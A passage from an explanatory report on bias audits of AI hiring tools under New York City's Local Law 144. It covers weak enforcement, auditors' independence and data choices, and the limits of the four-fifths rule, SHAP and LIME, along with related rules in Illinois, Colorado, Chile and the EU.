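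The city gave almost no guidance on choosing records, and one auditor said in an interview that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. The comparison is also open to manipulation because it is chosen after seeing the data. The city's rules compare everyone with whichever group turns out to have the highest rate, whereas older disparate impact analyses named the protected group in advance.

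Some auditors filled gaps in the data by guessing people's sex or race from their names, although the rules forbid it. Wrong guesses usually make groups look more alike. If an auditor of the original hiring tool misjudged the sex of a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, the impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.67. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male and half female. If it split both the selected and the rejected applicants this way, the impact ratio would be 1.0 even if the tool favored one sex.

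Independence was another weak point. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but several auditors had audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold those companies advice. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and called it independent. Two interviewees pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others argued that working closely with a client led to better data and so a better audit.

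The best evidence that employers withheld results on purpose also comes from auditors. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. These are the recollections of people who agreed to an interview, and outsiders cannot check them against the unpublished audits. But auditors are among the few people who have seen such audits, and their accounts fit the very favourable results that employers did publish.

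The documents are much weaker evidence of motive. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. It may have been hiding the result, or it may have stopped using the tool in New York. An auditor who used random scores may have wanted a good result, or may have lacked real data and thought the rules allowed it. An investigator would need emails, drafts and unpublished audits to establish intent.

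### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective".

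The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had made little use of its formal procedures or the city's own technology experts.

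The review took its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. It did not include employers that had hidden their audits or never commissioned one.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Applicants who don't know that software screened them also have no reason to call, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

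The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The changes include better reviews of published audits, more use of technical experts, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The department declined to investigate all the potential violations, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Employers may therefore face closer scrutiny than before if they publish a poor audit, but are still unlikely to attract attention if they publish nothing.

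Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But DLA Piper gives the same figures for the review of 32 companies.

### The four-fifths rule outside its proper use

The EEOC's four-fifths rule was a starting point for investigating a US employer's hiring. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) found that developers had turned it into software that measures or "removes" bias, sometimes for decisions unrelated to employment and in countries where US law does not apply. In June 2023 the chair of the EEOC cautioned against relying solely on the 80% threshold, calling the rule an initial check for investigators.

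The software usually applies the 0.8 threshold without the guidelines' other considerations, such as statistical significance, so a fair tool can easily fail. If a tool selects 30% of men and 30% of women in the long run, the lower selection rate divided by the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance in about three out of ten samples of 100 men and 100 women.

The rule can also miss a large disparity when most people get the good outcome. Suppose a bank's fraud software clears 98% of one group's transactions and 90% of another's. The ratio is 0.90/0.98 = 0.92, which passes. But the software flags 10% of the second group's transactions and only 2% of the first's, a rate five times as high. A ratio calculated from the flags would be 0.2, which fails. In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually obvious, but even there Gerchick and colleagues had to leave out two tools, a plagiarism detector and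 an image analysis system, because being "selected" by them was bad for the applicant.

Researchers cited by Kaye and Dixon also object that the rule doesn't account for the quality of the candidates. The rule doesn't specify which groups to compare, either. A developer who writes "0.8" into a program leaves these decisions to users, who may not know they are making them.

Vendors use the four-fifths rule to reassure customers. In a 2019 study of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, three explicitly mentioned the rule, and several said they tested their models for bias and fixed any they found. A customer who hears that a vendor's tool "meets the four-fifths rule" should ask how many people were in each group, what the cut-off was, and whose decisions the test covered.

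### Unsuitable measures in official toolkits

In a review for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, Kaye and Dixon examined guides, questionnaires and software that governments and international organisations offer for checking AI systems. More than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or contained at least one measure that researchers have found problematic when used outside its proper context. The measures Kaye and Dixon discuss are the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

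The 38% includes tools that only mention one of these measures, so it is not the share that give wrong answers. A guide that recommends SHAP to developers and explains its limits is much less of a problem than software that prints "no disparate impact" whenever a ratio exceeds 0.8. But an official document gives a measure authority, and a company can cite it to justify its choice of method even if the method doesn't suit its system. Six tools from national governments and 12 items in an OECD catalogue referred to SHAP or LIME.

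SHAP and LIME usually explain one decision, so they are a poor basis for generalizing about how a system treats women or older people. In *Risky Analysis*, an example model of California house prices gives a SHAP value of +0.92 for the median income in an area and −0.22 for the age of its houses. These numbers describe how the two features moved one estimate. They don't show whether the model would treat other areas the same way, or what would happen to actual prices if incomes rose. The results also depend on which features the analyst counts separately.

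Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations. A company could run it several times and show the auditor the version it liked best. SHAP and LIME can also fail if a company's software detects their artificial inputs.

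Some official bodies acknowledge the problem. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the tools in the review, warns that metrics "can be oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance". Such warnings help only if they reach the person using the software, so Kaye and Dixon want every tool to come with the results of any quality tests, instructions on when not to use it, and the names of its funders. They also want the organisations that publish catalogues of tools to check the ones they list.

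Chile's 2022 rules for government purchases of AI went further. They require an assessment of the fairness metrics as well as the system, and the accompanying guidance makes the public body, not the vendor, responsible for choosing suitable metrics. This makes it harder for a vendor to pick whichever metric its system passes. But the guidance still expects the public body to work with the vendor on the choice, so a buyer with little technical knowledge may accept the vendor's suggestion.

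### Duties to test for bias in late 2026

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the planned withdrawal of the EEOC guidelines would not change what employers have to publish. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has less to fear from them than in 2023. But the risk of private and state-law claims is still a reason to withhold bad results.

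Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that Illinois, by contrast, amended its Human Rights Act to require employers to give notice about their use of AI and to prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions, effective 1 January 2026. A flattering score is less likely to satisfy this ban, because a good impact ratio doesn't settle whether the employer discriminated. The ban may also encourage employers to test their tools privately. But notice alone gives rejected applicants no figures, and those who suspect discrimination would still need the employer's records to prove it.

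Colorado has a law against bias in insurers' algorithms, with rules that took effect in November 2023. Groves and colleagues point out that the law does not require independent audits, so outsiders must rely more on what insurers say about themselves.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains that the Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. By contrast, it describes the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, as mainly self-regulatory for companies that make or use high-risk systems. A company that assesses itself can choose the metric, the records and the version of the model, and outsiders may never see the alternatives. The paper also notes that audit reports are not always public, which makes it harder for auditors to learn from one another.

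Gerchick and colleagues propose a stricter version of the New York law. An employer would have to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and the agency would publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would identify the version of the tool, explain where the data came from, and include figures for applicants whose group is unknown. Such a register would make missing audits much easier to spot if employers could no longer decide whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues would therefore have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Under that definition, the employer that counts the tool's score equally with two recruiters' ratings would also need an audit.
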